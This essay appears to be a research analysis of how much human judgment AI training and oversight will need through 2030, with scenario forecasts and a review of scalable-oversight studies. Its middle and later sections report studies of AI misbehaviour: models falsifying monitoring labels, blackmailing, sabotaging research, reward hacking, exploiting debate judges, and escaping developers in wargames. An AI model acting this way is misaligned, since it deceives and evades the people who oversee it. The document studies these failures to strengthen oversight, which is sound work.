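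The strongest reason to expect a continuing human role is that much work has no automatic check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which matches the prompts in 29 benchmarks to a US government list of occupations, gives a rough idea of how much work still lacks public tests. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five prompts. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners.

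Mercor sells tests, so it benefits if coverage looks thin. The map also leaves out developers' private tasks and benchmarks that models have already mastered. But five prompts is a very low threshold for coverage, and many benchmarks for professional work rely on rubrics that experts had to write. The map therefore probably overstates how much work a program alone can check.

How long this gap lasts depends partly on what developers try to automate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Writing tasks and rubrics is a slow and expensive part of that loop, so it is an obvious thing to automate.

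Outside auditors could raise the human share. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire them by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor who asks how a company knows that its machine judges are reliable would need to see some human checks, though auditors might look only at security and release decisions. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but wants other limits on its pace to apply to the whole industry.

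### Three scenarios

The scenarios below describe what might be true of the leading American developers at the end of 2030. In the first, people still write most of the tasks and rubrics for open-ended work. In the second, models write most of them. The third applies instead of either if a law or audit standard requires at least three of the developers to have people check a minimum number of machine judgments in training.

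The first two scenarios use different yearly growth factors.

| Yearly growth factor | Experts remain the main cost | Models write most tasks and rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 1.3 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Machine judgments | 3 to 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Spending on people | 1.5 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Spending on machine judgment | 1.5 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

The third scenario could occur with either set of growth rates. It adds 150,000 human checks a year at $100 each, enough to look for a one-in-1,000 fault in each of 50 kinds of task. The table measures authority as the share of rubrics for open-ended work that people write or substantially rewrite. Those shares are judgments and don't come from the formula.

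| Human share | Invented run, 2026 | Experts remain the main cost | Models write most tasks and rubrics | A required minimum of human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By count, 2028 | 1.7% | 0.03–0.8% | 0.001–0.07% | 0.008–1% |
| By count, 2030 | | 0.0005–0.4% | Under 0.003% | Under 0.4% |
| Of spending on judgment, 2028 | 97% | 90–98% | 45–92% | 92–99% |
| Of spending on judgment, 2030 | | 70–99% | 2–77% | 42–99% |
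| By authority, 2028 | 100% | 75–95% | 30–70% | 30–95% |
| By authority, 2030 | | 50–90% | 5–50% | 5–90% |

The first scenario, in which experts remain the main cost, has a probability of about 30%. It is the closest to how developers behave in 2026 and fits OpenAI's plan to spend $8 billion. New products also keep creating new kinds of work to judge. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Difficulty managing experts might limit human work in this scenario. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easily but struggled to keep quality high as the numbers grew.

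An early sign of this scenario would be the usual price of a task rising well above $2,000 while developers still buy as many tasks as before. Another would be model developers continuing to increase their spending on Mercor, even as their share of its revenue falls.

The most likely outcome, at about 55%, is that models will write most tasks and rubrics by 2030. Four years is a long time at the current pace, and people who predicted slower progress have mostly been wrong. A small model trained with medical rubrics written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did almost as well as one trained with physicians' rubrics. Experts can also approve a model's draft much faster than they can write a task from scratch.

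The main obstacle to replacing people is work at the limit of a model's knowledge, where the model that writes the rubric and the model that judges by it may make the same mistake. Developers may therefore keep paying a smaller number of very good experts, which is why the spending range for 2030 is so wide. At the top of that range, people write fewer than half of the rubrics but still receive 77% of the money spent on judgment.

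The clearest early sign of a falling human share would be a developer cutting its contracts with experts and still releasing models that lawyers and doctors find better than the last ones. Layoffs alone would be weak evidence. Another sign would be vendors starting to sell mostly software and recorded work, with payments to contractors falling even faster than Mercor's margin forecast implies.

There is only about a 15% chance that a minimum of human checks will be required by 2030. The European and Californian rules require disclosure, and the White House accord is voluntary. China already expects people to check samples of labels, but that doesn't bind American developers. The estimate is as high as 15% because the politics could change within months if investigators traced a serious accident to a faulty machine judge, and auditors would then have a ready-made requirement to add.

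The rule's effect would depend heavily on its form. In the original projection, 150,000 checks would raise the human share by count in 2030 from 0.014% to 0.019%, at a cost of $15 million. Requiring people to check 1% of all machine judgments would mean 35 million checks and cost $3.5 billion. A sensible regulator would set a number of checks for each kind of task rather than a percentage. Early signs of such a rule would be auditors asking for the rate at which people disagree with machine judges, or the European Commission adding that rate to its template.

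The probabilities for the end of 2028 are about 60% for the first scenario, 30% for the second and 10% for the third. Contracts, habits and doubts about quality should slow the change at first, even if models are already good enough in some fields.

### Five questions that public data could settle

1. Will the minimum standards due under the White House accord by 31 January 2027 require people to check a sample of the automatic grades used in training? The published text would settle this. If the government publishes no text by the end of 2027, the answer is no. The probability is about 5%, because standards for internal controls are likely to be more general.

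2. Will the median hourly rate on the job board AITraining.jobs be at least $60 on 5 December 2028? It was $50 on the same day in 2026, so this tests the projection's assumption that human prices rise by 10% a year. The probability is about 35%. Expert rates may rise, but worldwide competition for simpler work holds the median down.

3. Will Mercor's benchmark map cover at least half of its 923 occupations at the end of 2028, using the same threshold of five prompts? It would have to go from 208 to 462. Developers and vendors are building tests quickly, but the map drops benchmarks once models master them, so the probability is about 30%.

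4. Will Anthropic state its spending on human data as a separate figure in an annual report for 2027? Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is its application to list on the Nasdaq exchange, and listed companies have to publish annual accounts. The filing already gives one large cost separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* reports that figure for the first half of 2026. Human data is probably a much smaller cost, and rivals would like to know it, so the probability is about 10%.

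5. By the end of 2029, will a published experiment find that rubrics written by a model train another model at least as well as rubrics written by practising lawyers or doctors? The model must write its rubrics without an expert's reference answer, both sets must cover the same prompts, and lawyers or doctors must judge the trained models' answers without knowing which is which. The probability is about 70%. Most of the doubt is about whether anyone will pay for the experts and publish the result, since developers could run this experiment privately and vendors might not like the answer.

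## What does oversight still need people to judge?

If people make only 0.014% of judgments in 2030, as projected above, they could still control training or have almost no say in it, depending on what those judgments are for. Human judgment has four functions in oversight: checking machine judges independently, deciding what standard the judges apply, representing the people a model affects, and keeping enough people skilled to do the other three. The table matches each function to the five human roles (writing, comparing, setting the standard, building the test and checking the result).

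| Function | Human roles it needs | Does a small share suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Checking the result, building the test | Yes, if the people are competent and see some cases chosen at random |
| Authority over the standard | Setting the standard, checking the result | By count, yes, but people need the final say over the whole standard |
| Representation | Comparing, setting the standard | By count, yes, but each affected group needs enough people |
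| Skill | Writing, comparing, checking the result | Only while people practise the same skills elsewhere |

### The argument for an independent check

The case for keeping some human checks has three steps:

1. A check catches a mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake.
2. Related models tend to make the same mistakes.
3. Some judgments must therefore come from outside that group of models.

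Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges miss the same thing. Suppose both judges read a set of false claims. One accepts a fraction p₁ of them, the other accepts p₂, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ. The fraction that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A developer who checks only the cases where the judges disagree will never see these claims. The table applies the formula to a machine judge that accepts 20% of the false statements about tenancy law in a set of boiler letters. The correlations for the two models are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, and the other inputs are invented.

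| Second judge | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the machine judge | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Model from another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Hurried person, unrelated mistakes | 40% | 0 | 8.0% |
| Hurried person who also trusts confident letters | 40% | 0.3 | 13.9% |
| Housing lawyer | 10% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

Some shared mistakes may be deliberate. Anthropic has published case studies in which leading models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels used to monitor AI. If a judge has such a tendency, a closely related model may have it too.

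Like a person, a unit test, a proof checker or a result in the real world comes from outside the group of related models, so the argument's conclusion applies to these checks too. People are necessary where no such check exists, and someone still has to decide what a test should measure.

### People make mistakes too

One objection is that people may be worse judges than the machines they check. *Judge AI* (2026) describes a repeat of earlier experiments on how human judges decide court cases, with a language model in the judges' place. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had.

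The table shows that a less accurate person can still add something, but it overstates the value of independence. A coin toss is perfectly independent and would reject half of the false claims the machine judge accepts, but it would also reject half of the true ones, and someone would have to sort through all the rejected claims.

The objection applies to hurried generalists, whose mistakes Wen and colleagues showed can resemble those of a simple automatic grader. It is much weaker for experts with enough time. *Judge AI* also raises the question of whether following the law more strictly makes a better judge. Student participants in the earlier experiments followed it about as strictly as the model did, yet few people would want them as judges. Accuracy tests can't settle that question, because it is about what the standard should be.

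### Could unrelated models supply the independence?

Results so far suggest that using a judge from another company does little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the judges' accuracy matters more than whether they come from different families.

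*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an architecture. But Goel and colleagues suggest that even an unusual architecture such as Mamba may not add enough variety.

Language models also make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. By the earlier formula for panels, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The comparison may make people look more independent than they are, because the two figures come from different questions. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the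 same direction.

One reason for the similarity is that models learn from one another. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that a version of Gemini had learned from demonstrations, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the demonstrations. Deleting the demonstrations for some small sets of prompts did not remove the traits, but replacing them with demonstrations from a different model did. Two companies that use the same teacher could therefore end up with judges that share its faults, even if both filter their data carefully.

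A company could train a judge on separate text, without any synthetic data from existing models. This would be expensive, and the company would still have to show that the new judge made different mistakes. To measure how correlated the mistakes are, it would need to know which claims are false, and for open-ended work that usually means asking people.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without labels. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share a mistake. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the mistake. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes. Such checks can reduce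 the number of cases that people have to read, but they work only for claims with a clear opposite.

### Judging work beyond human ability

Some work may be too difficult for any person to judge. A housing lawyer can check a tenancy letter, but perhaps not a thousand-page legal argument written by a model with more legal knowledge. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor, have developed several methods for extending human judgment.

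In assisted critique, a model points out possible faults and the evidence for them, and a person decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test on requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one. For one class of major errors, the rate of correct rejections rose by 33 points. However, reviewers may look only where the assistant points, and an assistant related to the machine judge may miss the same faults as the judge. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict first, as the raters for *PrivacyAlign* did.

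In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several models as judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each. For comparison, some judges questioned a single model that argued for one statement.

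| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One model argues | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, while hearing from one model did not. But with 507 people spread over five experiments, 57.6% is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give. Both models in the table were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experiment deliberately included people who started with the wrong general belief. Still, it shows that people can learn from a debate without becoming better judges than a model.

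Carro and colleagues also found that when similar machine judges discussed their answers, a minority that was right switched to the wrong answer more often than a minority that was wrong switched to the right one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

In earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but often failed otherwise. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to narrow a disagreement to a point the judge can verify. For example, if two models disagree about whether a tenant may withhold rent, they might trace the disagreement to one clause of the tenancy agreement, which a person can read in a minute.

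Developers can also use a debate's outcome as a reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a version in which a weak judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues report that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback in one 2026 experiment, but that the debaters in another learned to exploit the judge.

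### How oversight changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated each model's general ability with Elo scores from people's votes between chatbots. A model rated 400 points below another would win one vote in eleven against it. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed at that gap.

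| Game | The overseer's job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and three steps with an 80% chance each will all succeed only 51% of the time. In each of the four games, the success rate falls further as the gap grows.

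The exact figures are weak evidence about real oversight because models played every overseer, the Wargames were role-play, and the debaters always argued for opposite sides, whereas real ones might cooperate to deceive the judge. The differences between the games are more informative. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, so improving the judge is worthwhile. Engels and colleagues note that the hidden sabotage was often obvious to people, even though it could get past the models. This is a small example of why an outside check can help even when the overseer is not more capable overall.

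Another approach is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and, ideally, outperforms the supervisor. Suppose contractors label boiler letters and are wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are random, training largely averages them out, and the strong model may judge 90% of letters correctly. But if the contractors consistently prefer confident letters, the model can learn that preference too.

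Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude searched for better ways to use weak models to teach strong ones. If this kind of search succeeds, people could supply fewer labels, but they would still need trustworthy answers on some hard cases to check whether the strong model had learned the task or the weak model's bias.

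### The case against relying on human judgment

Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgment itself limits models. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because a model trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They say that a model trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and could have moved beyond them only by testing ideas against the world.

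They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of a model's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, which a program checked, so people supplied about 0.1% of the proofs.

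Silver and Sutton are probably right about any field where results are quick and easy to measure. Grounded rewards also satisfy the independence argument, since a failed exam doesn't depend on a machine judge's opinion. A person's own report can be grounded too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

Deciding which results should count is difficult. A model that writes a tenant's letter about a broken boiler could be rewarded if the landlord repairs it by 20 November. But a threat to withhold rent might achieve this and still lead to the tenant losing the flat a year later. Silver and Sutton propose letting users state a goal and report how satisfied they are, then adjusting the reward accordingly. They describe this as a small amount of human data guiding a large amount of learning. But user satisfaction can be a poor guide,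 as OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT's flattery suggests.

They also acknowledge that models acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and could be harder to interpret. They expect that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. This is reasonable for minor mistakes, such as a bad cake, but less so for mistakes that nobody notices or that can't be undone. Their proposal would eliminate most of the work of comparing outputs, but it would be more important for people to choose the right goals and check what the model does to reach them.

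### Who decides the standard?

People can hold authority over the standard while making very few judgments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. An episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) describes it as a 20,000-word document that Anthropic uses both for training on examples and for reinforcement learning. A person can read it in about an hour and a half, but nobody could read the billions of machine judgments it might guide.

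The constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so models have helped write the standard for later models. This doesn't necessarily weaken human authority, because a model may well spot a contradiction that its human co-authors missed. But a model might also suggest wording that suits its existing habits. People keep their authority only if they understand each change, can reject it, and sometimes check how models interpret the text. They have little control if the judge model's understanding of "helpful" has drifted, even when the text hasn't changed.

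### Can a written standard replace labels?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a written standard can replace much of the labelling. It tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

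| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and it produced a model that did better in a broader automated assessment. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and nobody labelled the examples by hand. Without the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, so most of the improvement came from applying the standard carefully.

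In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related tests, the benefits of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

Old preference labels were less useful. Choosing good examples with Anthropic's existing preference model gave worse results than choosing them with a machine judge. The researchers think the preference model was a poor guide to how to behave in these dilemmas. Anthropic's safety data at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave models tools and let them act alone.

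Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalise much better than others. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that the models had not fully learned what they were taught.

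A written standard can therefore replace many of the labels that teach a model how to behave, but not the checks that show whether the teaching worked. A good score on a familiar test is weak evidence that it did. Checking is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more of what led to an answer. They will increasingly need tools that examine its internal activity.

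### Speaking for the people affected

Representation means giving a say to the people a model affects, and a machine can't do that by predicting their answers. For example, when a model writes a letter for a tenant, a lawyer and a constitution can help make the letter good, but neither represents the landlord who receives it.

As with audits, the number of people needed depends on variety, here the number of groups a developer wants to hear from. A developer needs about 1,070 randomly chosen people to estimate one group's opinion on one question to within 3 points with 95% confidence. For 20 groups, that is about 21,000 people, or $214,000 at $10 an answer. Their answers would be a negligible share of billions of judgments, but collecting only 1% of them would leave about 11 people per group, too few for that precision.

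Developers have started to consult on this scale. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a study, published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so people in the landlord's position had a say only if they were also users. A survey also gives people influence only if the developer changes something as a result. A stronger form of representation would let people outside the company propose changes to the standard and require the developer to respond.

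### Keeping people able to judge

All of this assumes that competent people will be available, but their advantage over machines is already disappearing in some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

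In that experiment, results on public benchmarks determined which methods worked. Chen and colleagues warn that automated research is riskier where no such benchmark exists and a flawed human judgment could let a mistake through. But people usually learn to judge hard cases by working on easier ones, and machines are taking over the easier ones. How quickly this will erode people's skill is uncertain.

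Audits won't give experts enough practice to keep up their skills. The 150,000 yearly checks in the scenario with a required minimum would take 36 minutes each, or 90,000 hours in total. That is full-time work for about 50 people, or one for each of the 50 kinds of task, which is too few to sustain a profession. For now, developers can rely on doctors and lawyers who stay skilled by treating patients and advising clients. If models take over much of that work, the supply of independent experts could shrink just as their judgments become harder to replace.

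Developers could slow the decline by having experts solve some cases from scratch before they see the machine's judgment. They could also plant known faults among the cases, because someone who expects to see one fault in 1,000 may stop looking. The problem is more urgent in AI research, which has no large outside profession to draw on. The people who can judge whether a new training method is safe mostly learned how by developing such methods.
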